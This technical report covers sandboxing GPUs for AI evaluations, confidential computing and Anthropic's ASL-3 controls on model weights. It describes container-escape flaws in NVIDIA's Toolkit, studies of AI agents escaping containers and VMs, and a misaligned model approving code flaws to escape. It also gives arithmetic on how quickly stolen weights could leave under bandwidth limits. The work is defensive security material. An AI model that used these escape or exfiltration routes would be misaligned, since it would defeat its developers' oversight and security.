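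The IOMMU sits between the device and memory, and translates each address the device uses according to a table that the host controls. Suppose the host places a VM's 64 GB of memory at host addresses 128 GB to 192 GB. If the GPU requests address 10 GB, the IOMMU sends the request to 138 GB. If it requests address 70 GB, the table has no entry, and the IOMMU blocks the request.

The IOMMU can isolate only traffic that passes through it. Two devices behind the same PCIe switch may be able to exchange data without it. Linux therefore sorts devices into groups that it can isolate from one another, and a group can have only one owner. If two GPUs are in the same group, the operator can't give them to different VMs.

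Linux also has a mode that hands over devices without an IOMMU. Its setting has "unsafe" in the name, and an operator who runs untrusted code should leave it off.

The IOMMU can't stop a GPU from changing memory that it has permission to use. A driver shares some memory with the GPU, so a compromised GPU could attack the driver by writing misleading data there. Passthrough limits the harm because that driver runs in the tenant's VM.

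### A virtual machine with a vGPU

Passthrough gives each GPU to one VM. To share a GPU between VMs, NVIDIA's current vGPU software uses SR-IOV (single-root I/O virtualization), a standard that lets one device appear to the host as several.

An SR-IOV device has a physical function, which controls the whole device, and several virtual functions, which can run work but not control the device. Each virtual function has its own identity on the PCIe connection, and the device attaches that identity to every memory request the function makes. The IOMMU can therefore use a different address translation table for each virtual function, although all the requests come from the same chip.

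A VM gets its vGPU in these steps:

1. The host keeps the physical function and runs NVIDIA's vGPU management software.
2. The hypervisor gives the VM one virtual function.
3. The VM loads its own guest driver, which sends work through that function.
4. The GPU runs the VMs' work in turns, or at the same time in separate MIG partitions.

The IOMMU protects the host's memory but doesn't control memory on the GPU, where the separation between tenants depends on the chip and NVIDIA's management software. Time-sliced vGPUs also don't prevent the timing and cache leaks described earlier, including the one that Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated between VMs.

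| Method | Driver that handles the workload's requests | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Container Toolkit, host kernel, driver |
| Container behind gVisor | The host's, for the requests gVisor forwards | gVisor and its filter, a small part of the host kernel, driver |
| VM with passthrough | The VM's own | Hypervisor, VFIO, IOMMU, GPU firmware |
| VM with a vGPU | The VM's own, with NVIDIA's software on the host | Hypervisor, VFIO, IOMMU, GPU firmware, NVIDIA's host software, separation inside the chip |

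The table lists what keeps a workload away from the host. With passthrough, that isolation doesn't depend on the NVIDIA driver, but the tenant still relies on the driver for the security of its own VM.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Three serious flaws in the Container Toolkit show why the software that sets up a container matters as much as the driver. Each has a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws.

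CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, became public in September 2024. In the Toolkit's default configuration, a specially prepared container image (the package of files from which a container starts) could gain access to the host's files. SUSE lists severity scores of 9.0 from NVIDIA and 8.3 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) that an attacker could then run code on the host and tamper with its data. The flaw also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the Toolkit across Kubernetes clusters.

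The first fix was incomplete (Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* links to press coverage). In February 2025, NVIDIA patched CVE-2025-23359, which has almost the same description, and operators who had updated in 2024 had to update again.

CVE-2025-23266 followed in July 2025. The flaw was in code that the Toolkit runs while a container starts, and it could let an attacker run their own code with elevated permissions. NVIDIA rated it critical, with a score of 9.0, in a bulletin that CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces. Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, says a malicious container could use it to gain full control of the host.

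| Flaw | Affected Toolkit versions | Fixed in Toolkit | Affected GPU Operator versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | Up to 24.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Up to 24.9.1 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 |

Exposure also depended on configuration. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) notes that the first flaw didn't affect systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), another way of describing a GPU to a container. But in Toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the July 2025 flaw affected only systems that used CDI. An operator who switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw and didn't update later would have been exposed to the second.

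Wiz says the Toolkit supports many managed AI and GPU services at all the major cloud providers. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports an estimate by Wiz, which sells cloud security, that the July 2025 flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Having the affected software doesn't mean an attacker can reach it. The risk was greatest for services that run customer-supplied containers.

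An AI developer with no outside customers could be in a similar position if its evaluations use container images from public benchmarks, or if an agent can build and start containers itself. An agent that could only run commands in a container the evaluator had built would have had less opportunity to use these flaws.

gVisor might not have helped, because an operator can start it through the same Toolkit, whose setup code still runs on the host. If the Toolkit runs inside a VM, these flaws would expose only that VM.

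#### Agents that try to get out

*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), summarizes a 2026 study by AISI and the University of Oxford. The study found that the strongest models could often escape badly configured containers when told to try. All the escapes used publicly known weaknesses.

VMs are harder to escape than containers, but escape is still possible. Fame Systems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) reports that an OpenAI cybersecurity model broke out of a VM three times in a test by a researcher at Trail of Bits. Developers who test a model's hacking ability should therefore assume it may reach the host, and should keep weights and useful credentials off that machine.

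### Separating the links between GPUs

Passthrough alone doesn't separate GPUs that have direct links to each other. The IOMMU checks a GPU's requests to the host's memory over PCIe, but NVLink traffic goes from one GPU to another, often through chips called NVSwitches, and never reaches the IOMMU.

NVIDIA (2019), in a guide to its Fabric Manager software that now also covers newer chips, describes two ways to separate tenants' links on an eight-GPU machine. In the first, which NVIDIA calls full passthrough, each VM gets its own switches as well as its own GPUs:

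1. The hypervisor picks a group of GPUs and switches that no other VM is using.
2. It resets them.
3. It blocks the links that lead out of the group.
4. It starts the VM, and resets the group again when the VM shuts down.

Smaller VMs lose bandwidth because they get fewer switches:

| GPUs in the VM | Active NVLinks per A100 (of 12) | Active NVLinks per H100 or B200 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 18 |
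| 4 | 6 | Not available |
| 2 | 2 | Not available |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A two-GPU job on A100s has 17% (2 ÷ 12) of the usual link bandwidth. On H100s, the same job would have to either take all eight GPUs and leave six idle, or use two GPUs without NVLink.

The second way, called shared NVSwitch, lets two-GPU and four-GPU VMs use more of their links because tenants share the switches. One privileged service VM controls all the switches, and the tenants' VMs get only GPUs. Before a tenant starts, the operator chooses a partition, which is a group of GPUs that may communicate with each other. Fabric Manager, which runs in the service VM, then programs the switches to block traffic to any GPU outside that partition. When the tenant leaves, Fabric Manager removes the partition's routes.

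The service VM needs few resources (NVIDIA uses two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory), but every tenant has to trust it. On H100 and later machines, the tenants' GPUs send it configuration requests over NVLink. A flaw in how Fabric Manager handles these requests might let a tenant attack the software that enforces the partitions.

Partitions matter even more in systems where NVLink connects GPUs in many machines. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that the default partition lets all the GPUs communicate, so an administrator has to create separate partitions for evaluations and production. Each GPU then belongs to only one partition, and each link to one tenant. But NVIDIA warns that changing the partitions disrupts running work and advises operators to pause jobs first, so a developer can't easily move GPUs between production and evaluations every few hours.

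The scheduler also needs the partition layout. In an example from Red Hat, GPUs 0 to 3 form one group and GPUs 4 to 7 another. If the scheduler gives a job GPUs 1 and 5, those two GPUs can't communicate over NVLink and the job runs much more slowly. Operators can prevent this by labelling each GPU with its group.

### TPUs and other chips

Cloud providers mostly allocate other AI chips whole, in groups of fixed sizes. Google rents out TPUs in slices, which are sets of connected chips, and gives the customer VMs on the machines that host them. Amazon offers VMs with a set number of its Trainium chips. AMD's Instinct GPUs support SR-IOV, so an operator can also give VMs separate virtual functions. Red Hat says this isolates drivers more completely than MIG but has higher overhead.

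### What the stronger boundaries cost

Passthrough should have little effect on throughput, because the VM's driver controls the GPU without going through the hypervisor. The Linux kernel documentation lists low latency and high bandwidth among passthrough's benefits, and gVisor's developers claim "negligible" overhead for GPU work, but neither gives measurements. Red Hat doesn't quantify the overhead of SR-IOV either, so an operator would have to measure the overhead on its own jobs. With vGPUs, waiting for a turn on the GPU is likely to slow jobs much more than virtualization itself.

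gVisor can noticeably slow work outside the GPU. Northflank, which sells sandbox hosting, puts the overhead at 10% to 30% for workloads that read and write a lot of data. A 20-minute coding test of this kind would take 22 to 26 minutes, which could push an agent past a time limit.

**Start-up time.** MicroVMs, small VMs with very few simulated devices, start quickly. Northflank says that Firecracker, a widely used microVM program, starts one in about 125 milliseconds, adds less than 5 MiB of memory to each and can start up to 150 per second on one host. For 1,000 sandboxes with 512 MiB each:

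1,000 ÷ 150 per second ≈ 7 seconds to start them all

5 MiB ÷ 512 MiB ≈ 1% extra memory

These are a vendor's figures for another organization's software, but even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would be small for tests that run for minutes.

A VM with a GPU takes longer to prepare because the hypervisor has to reset the GPU, and the VM has to load the driver and often a model. For short tests, this can take up much of the GPU's time, as with the four-minute reset and reload in the earlier example.

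**Flexibility.** Each method also limits what an operator can run:

- **gVisor** works only with selected GPUs and driver versions. It doesn't provide the device files that MIG mainly uses, so an operator can't count on combining the two.
- **Passthrough** takes the GPU away from everything else on the host. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes a version for agent sandboxes that is still experimental and doesn't support Arm processors.
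- **vGPU** depends on software that NVIDIA doesn't distribute publicly. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* advises against one Linux distribution for this reason.

### Which boundary suits which evaluation

A sandbox without a GPU should run in a microVM if the model's safeguards are off or the test measures hacking ability. A microVM adds little overhead, and an agent that takes over the sandbox's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor. OpenAI moved to microVMs after its July 2026 incident. The UK AI Security Institute offers containers for getting started and VMs for high-risk evaluations. gVisor is a reasonable choice for large numbers of lower-risk tests, especially on Kubernetes. In all these cases, the host should have no GPUs or weights, since the sandbox needs neither.

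A research task in which an agent writes GPU code needs a VM with passthrough. A container would let that code send requests to the host's driver, and gVisor would forward many of them. If the task needs one GPU, the operator should turn off that GPU's NVLinks. If it needs several, the GPUs should have their own fabric partition. A vGPU can save money on small tasks, but it is suitable only when the neighbouring VMs hold nothing confidential and signalling between tenants doesn't matter.

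A test that needs the weights puts them inside the same boundary as the test code. The VM protects the host and other tenants, but any code that can read the weights can send them wherever the VM's network allows. The best arrangement is to give one VM all eight GPUs in a machine, and to use several such VMs for a very large model. This keeps every NVLink available and leaves no other tenant on those machines. The operator should also block egress, give the VM a credential that opens only that model's files, and check results before they leave. After the test, the operator should reset the GPUs and clear GPU and host memory.

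Testers who only need the model's answers don't need this arrangement, because the weights can stay on an inference server on a different host.

Even if a VM has a physical machine to itself, an administrator or intruder who controls the host can copy the weights from the VM's memory, because the hypervisor can read it.

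## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

With confidential computing, the host still starts a virtual machine and assigns it a GPU, but it can't read the VM's memory, because the processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never has. Such a VM is called a confidential VM. Intel's version of the technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

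*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that NVIDIA's design covers, including attacks by host software, replays of old messages and basic physical attacks, such as recording PCIe traffic. The GPU also lets a technician using the server's remote-management controller see only the card's general health. The design doesn't cover "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service, so a hostile operator can still switch the machine off.

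Confidential computing protects a developer that rents GPUs from the cloud provider and from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. In a developer's own data centers, it protects against host administrators and against an agent that escapes from an evaluation onto the host. Even if the agent took over the host, it would find only encrypted data in a confidential VM's memory.

### From an encrypted file to the GPU

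Attestation is a signed hardware report of which firmware and software a machine is running. A developer can use it to decide whether a machine may have the key to its weights:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The host starts a confidential VM and hands it the GPU. The processor records a measurement of the software that the VM loads.
3. The driver in the VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key. The host carries their messages but can't work out the key.
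4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report. The GPU uses a private key that NVIDIA built into the chip.
5. A verification service compares both reports with known-good values.
6. If they match, a key service sends the VM the key to the weight file.
7. The VM fetches the encrypted file from storage and decrypts it in its own memory.
8. The driver encrypts the weights again with the session key and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the GPU and the host can both reach.
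9. The GPU copies the data from the buffer, decrypts it into protected memory and starts computing.

The weights are in plain form at some of these points:

| Location | Form of the weights |
|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted with the developer's key |
| The VM's memory | Plain to software in the VM, encrypted to the host |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted with the session key |
| GPU memory on an H100 or B300 | Plain, behind a hardware barrier that keeps the host out |
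| Compute units | Plain |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plain on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell |

Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the GPU restricts access to this memory but doesn't encrypt it. The second account fits NVIDIA's description better, since Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU decrypts data as it enters protected memory. High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the GPU, which makes it hard to tap. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips and, according to NVIDIA's driver notes (2025), encrypts the traffic to them.

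The link between the VM and the GPU also needs protection against tampering. Each message carries a tag that the receiver recalculates, so a changed message fails the check. Both ends count messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host records a valid message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and the GPU rejects it.

Step 6 enforces the check. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which normally happens after attestation. But according to NVIDIA's driver notes, a user can do this by hand. A VM could therefore run without passing any check, and the weights stay safe only because the key service runs elsewhere and withholds the key. The key service should also refuse GPUs in NVIDIA's developer mode, which fail attestation. This mode encrypts the link but leaves open the performance counters, which could leak information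 about a job.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests. The attestation report therefore describes the machine as it was at startup. If an attacker takes over the inference server a week later, the report that the key service has already accepted won't reflect it.

When the VM shuts down, the GPU cleans up its state, and the hardware destroys the keys to the VM's memory. Any encrypted data left behind is then unreadable, which removes part of the leftover-data problem described earlier.

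### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA has extended confidential computing from single GPUs to groups of GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, the single-GPU driver came out in February 2024 and the multi-GPU driver in February 2025.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, with hardware for direct encrypted access | Encrypted |
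| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential environment | One, or all eight in a machine | One, two, four or eight | A rack of 72 |
| GPU memory | Access restricted, not encrypted | The same on the B300; the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts memory traffic | Inside the rack's protected environment |

On Hopper, the eight-GPU mode gives one VM the whole machine, including its NVLink switches. Traffic over NVLink is unencrypted, so its protection depends on nobody else having access to the links.

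Blackwell's encrypted links let several confidential tenants share one set of switches. Yin and Wang ran two VMs with two B300s each on the same machine, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. In a two-GPU VM, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB per second. But the host still runs Fabric Manager, and a tenant can't attest that software or its routing tables. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the tenant still has to trust the host to route it correctly.

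Product descriptions can include features that the software does not yet support. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but its driver notes from the same month allowed only one per VM. A user later reported in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed eight-GPU support for both the B200 and the B300.

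Eight B300s can hold a very large model. Yin and Wang saw 267 GiB of memory on each, or about 287 GB:

8 × 287 GB ≈ 2,300 GB

A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 2,000 GB, which leaves about 300 GB of one machine's memory for conversations in progress. If a model needs a second machine, the connection between the two is slower because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends.

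Vera Rubin is meant to ease this limit. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. The performance measurements below come from Hopper and Blackwell.

### No sign of a driver for confidential MIG

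Later documents don't indicate that NVIDIA has released the driver Gu and colleagues needed to test MIG with confidential computing. NVIDIA's August 2025 driver notes list single-GPU and eight-GPU modes but no MIG mode, and describe MPS as unsupported. According to the white paper from that month, VMs don't share the GPUs assigned to them. The tests in NVIDIA's July 2026 article also used whole GPUs.

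In another forum thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that NVIDIA's first white paper showed several confidential tenants on one GPU and that the newer edition doesn't. Someone replies that the hardware might support this with MIG, but that they haven't tried it.

An operator should plan on a whole GPU as the smallest confidential unit. This avoids timing leaks between MIG partitions but leaves capacity idle when a job is small.

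### Why moving data costs more than computing on it

Once the weights are in protected GPU memory, the GPU works on unencrypted data, so computation has no encryption overhead. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 1,573.7 trillion operations per second without confidential computing and 1,569.8 trillion with it, a loss of 0.2%.

The rate at which one program moved data into the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second, because the CPU has to encrypt everything and stage it in the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core per GPU does this encryption at a time, so adding threads doesn't help.

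Small transfers slow down most because each has a fixed overhead. Inference software makes many of them while generating an answer. It normally hides the delay by copying data while the GPU calculates, but in confidential mode it has to wait for each copy to finish. Yin and Wang found that one type of small copy took 44 times as long, 1,389 microseconds instead of 31.7.

Sending the GPU its instructions also costs more. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per instruction without confidential computing and 15.7 with it. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with eight requests at a time. Each step, which adds one token to every answer, involved about 185 instructions:

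185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A step that took 4.5 milliseconds therefore took 6.8, and throughput fell by a third. The extra 2.3 milliseconds would matter less with more requests in each step. Developers can also bundle many instructions into one, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The two teams disagree about which of these causes most of the delay. Yin and Wang tested whether slow instructions were responsible and concluded that nearly all the delay came from small copies instead. The teams used different models and software, so both could be right about their own systems. In either case, the delay comes from traffic between the VM and the GPU, and changes to the inference software can remove much of the delay.

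### Measured overhead

The early results came from Hopper GPUs. A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Yin and Wang write that computation itself stayed within a few percent of normal speed in that period. On faster chips, the fixed time needed for each transfer is a larger share of the total. In one of their comparisons, the same software and workload lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300.

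The table gives the loss of throughput in 2026 tests on Blackwell:

| Study | Model and GPUs | Requests at once | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s, 1,024-token prompts | 4 to 256 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | The same, 8,192-token prompts | 4 to 256 | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), eight B200s | 32 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, four B200s | 32 | 1.5% |
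| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, modified software | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B, one B300, default settings | 128 | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | The same, with one scheduling feature off | 128 | 9% |

NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across the 14 results in its own table is about 3.9%, so 96% would be more typical. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, which makes their large differences more reliable than their small ones. All three sets of figures come from companies with an interest in confidential computing. Even so, all three show that a carefully configured server loses a few percent, and the higher figures show what an operator may lose with default software.

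Confidential computing reduces performance more when answers are short. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token ones. GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A multiple-choice evaluation, with long questions and one-word answers, may therefore slow down more than an agent evaluation in which the model writes at length.

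Training involves more communication between GPUs than inference does. With confidential computing on, each training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Evaluators who fine-tune a model inside a confidential VM should expect a similar slowdown.

Some evaluations need changes to work in confidential mode. CUDA's usual timing function is unreliable in this mode, partly because precise timers could help a side-channel attack. Asad and Grunseid found that it could return negative times. A test that scores GPU programs on speed would need another clock. It should also compare only programs run in the same mode, because a program that sends the GPU many short tasks slows down more than one that sends a few long tasks.

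#### Loading a model

Slow model loading makes it harder for a developer to move GPUs between production and evaluations. With its default loader, the inference program vLLM took 287 seconds to load the 59 GiB GPT-OSS-120B into a B300 GPU in confidential mode. That is longer than the four-minute reload that left owners at Ant Group with little GPU time to lend.

Most of those 287 seconds were avoidable, because the link can carry the file in about six seconds at 11.3 GB per second. Yin and Wang wrote a loader that prepares several GPU contexts in advance and sends data through them at the same time. It loaded the file in 8.4 seconds.

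For a 1 TB model spread evenly over eight GPUs, the link sets this lower limit:

125 GB per GPU ÷ 11.3 GB per second ≈ 11 seconds

Without encryption, the limit would be about 2.3 seconds. Either delay is acceptable when a developer moves a group of GPUs a few times a day.

Blackwell also has hardware for TDISP, a faster standard that lets the GPU access a confidential VM's memory directly over an encrypted link, without a bounce buffer. The CPU has to support it too, and in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for systems like theirs.

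### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU's memory rather than the GPU. The attacker needs administrator control of the server's software and enough physical access to place a device between a DDR5 memory module and the motherboard. The researchers built the device for less than $1,000.

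Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. By watching for repeated ciphertext, researchers recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with a signing key can produce a valid report for an unprotected machine. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, because a GPU's own report is of little use if the VM controlling the GPU is fake.

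Model weights are at risk in step 6, because a key service that accepts a forged report releases the decryption key, and the attacker can then read the weights without breaking into the GPU. The forged report could come from a server that the attacker owns, so guarding the developer's own building isn't enough. The key service should release keys only to machines on the developer's list, in buildings where the developer controls who can open a server.

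Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. NVIDIA's white paper had excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" two months earlier. But it also lists protection against devices attached to PCIe and DDR memory as a goal, under basic physical attacks. TEE.fail used such a device, and the device was cheap enough that it's hard to call the attack sophisticated.

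Confidential computing remains useful against an intruder who controls a host over the network and against an agent that has escaped from its sandbox, because neither can carry out TEE.fail.

### What encryption doesn't stop

In June 2025, Anthropic published research with the security company Pattern Labs on confidential inference, in which a server decrypts prompts only inside a protected environment that can prove what code it is running. Anthropic presented the method as a way to protect customers' data and model weights. The research describes a design and isn't evidence that Anthropic serves all its models this way.

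Any such design has to give the inference server the unencrypted weights. If the server has a flaw that lets a customer's request run code, that code runs inside the protected VM and can read whatever the server can. Attestation wouldn't prevent this, because it shows that the VM started with the approved software, and that software contains the flaw.

If an agent writes part of the fine-tuning code for an evaluation with authorised access to the weights, that code can send the weights out over the network from a confidential VM just as it could from an ordinary one. Model-written code should therefore be sandboxed in a separate VM without the key to the weights, even if both VMs are confidential.

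Confidential computing can also make misuse harder to see. The host can't inspect the VM's memory, so security software on the host won't detect a program inside the VM that is collecting weights. The operator has to watch the VM's network traffic from outside and build any other monitoring into the approved software.

The protection also depends on who controls the key service. An employee who can add a software version to the service's approved list can make it release the key to a program that copies the weights. Requiring two people to approve each change, and building the software from reviewed code, would make this harder. Encryption would not prevent such a theft even if it worked as designed, so a developer also needs limits on staff access and outgoing traffic.

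## Anthropic's ASL-3 controls on model weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes how the company limits both staff access to model weights and outbound traffic from the systems that hold them. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of protections in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model but could not rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

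Part of ASL-3 makes the model harder to misuse through Anthropic's own products. The rest protects the weights, because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's monitoring or safeguards.

### Who can reach the weights

In Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the company argued that nobody should have permanent access to the systems that train and run the most advanced models. By May 2025, an employee who needed access to weights had to go through these steps:

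1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves the request at that time.
4. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

When a second person must approve access to the weights, an intruder who takes over one employee's account can't reach them with that account alone. Security staff also have fewer access grants to watch, so an unusual one is easier to notice. The method works only if the second person examines the request, and someone who approves many routine requests may accept a false reason.

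Most researchers shouldn't need direct access to the weights. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024, including research tools that work without such access. Such tools suit ordinary evaluations, which only send requests to the inference server.

The server has to read the weight files every time it starts, and nobody can approve each read by hand. Anyone who can change the server's code could therefore make it copy the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, which shows who made them. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. A person should still review any change to the systems that contain Claude, because a misaligned model might approve a flaw that would help it escape.

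Anthropic uses allowlisting on employees' devices, which means that they run only approved programs. This blocks simple malware, but it can't prevent the misuse of an approved program. For example, if the list includes a Python interpreter, a malicious Python script may still run. Allowlisting is also a poor fit for evaluation sandboxes, where an agent often has to run code it has just written.

Anthropic's 2024 plans also included fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an attempt is strong evidence of an intruder.

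### What a bandwidth limit buys

The most unusual control is a limit on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. The arithmetic is the same as for the covert channels between GPU partitions, but at network speeds:

1 TB = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

These rates are only examples, because Anthropic didn't publish its own. In May 2025, it called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, but it didn't claim they were that low yet.

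The limit gives the developer time to detect a theft and stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for handling suspicious activity by agents, which shows how long a response may take. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a problem in another 30 minutes. In that hour, a thief could take 450 GB at 1 gigabit per second, or 45% of a 1 TB model. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would get 450 MB, or less than 0.05%.

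A developer can also start from the time it expects to need. If it might take 30 days to discover an intruder, the limit for a 1 TB model is:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 megabits per second

This has to cover all outgoing connections together, and the thief may not need to send the full 1 TB. The table shows how much the estimate depends on both.

| What leaves | Size | Combined rate | Time |
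|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 TB | 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| The model with half as many bits per weight | 500 GB | 1 megabit per second | 46 days |
| The whole model, through 100 machines at once | 1 TB | 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| A model with 8 billion one-byte parameters | 8 GB | 1 megabit per second | 18 hours |
| A collection of research code | 100 MB | 1 megabit per second | 13 minutes |
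| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 1 megabit per second | Under a millisecond |

Storing each weight in fewer bits makes a model somewhat less accurate, but a thief might accept that. If each of the 100 machines sends a different part of the model, the total can far exceed the limit on any one machine. Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to stop the theft of small secrets such as encryption keys. A stolen key could be as valuable as the weights if the thief already has an encrypted copy of them, perhaps from a backup.

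Ordinary answers also take up bandwidth. Suppose that a developer's servers write one million tokens per second, at about four bytes per token:

1,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32 megabits per second

At that rate, 1 TB could leave in 2.9 days. The developer can't set the limit below what its customers need, so it also has to make sure the servers send only genuine answers. Separate limits for each connection help, because a storage server that never connects to customers needs hardly any outside bandwidth.

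Some legitimate transfers are also large. Copying a 1 TB model to a new data center at 1 megabit per second would take three months, so the developer needs a faster route, which a thief would try to use. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as remaining work. A thief with physical access could avoid the network, since 1 TB fits on a portable drive.

Anthropic wrote that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. Limiting bandwidth helps it prepare because it has to find out which data leave its systems and why. An air gap would be easier to apply to stored weights than to a model that answers customers over the internet.

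### Which attackers the standard covers

Anthropic defines ASL-3 security by the attackers it should stop. Under this standard, the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

| Covered by ASL-3 | Excluded from ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using unknown flaws |
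| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted methods | State programs that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees who can't get access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic leaves out the most capable outside groups because it expects the model to add little to the harm they can already do. This argument is plausible for a government with its own weapons program, but weaker if the government might lose control of the stolen weights or pass them on.

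According to Anthropic, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. On May 14, 2025, shortly before ASL-3 took effect, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, which includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. The exclusion therefore covers the people who use the two-person procedure. The procedure still makes theft by one of them harder, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 would prevent it.

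Progress in AI also undermines the assumption that few groups can develop new attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricts access to these abilities. If a similar model became widely available, many of the groups that ASL-3 is meant to defend against could use methods it was not designed to stop.

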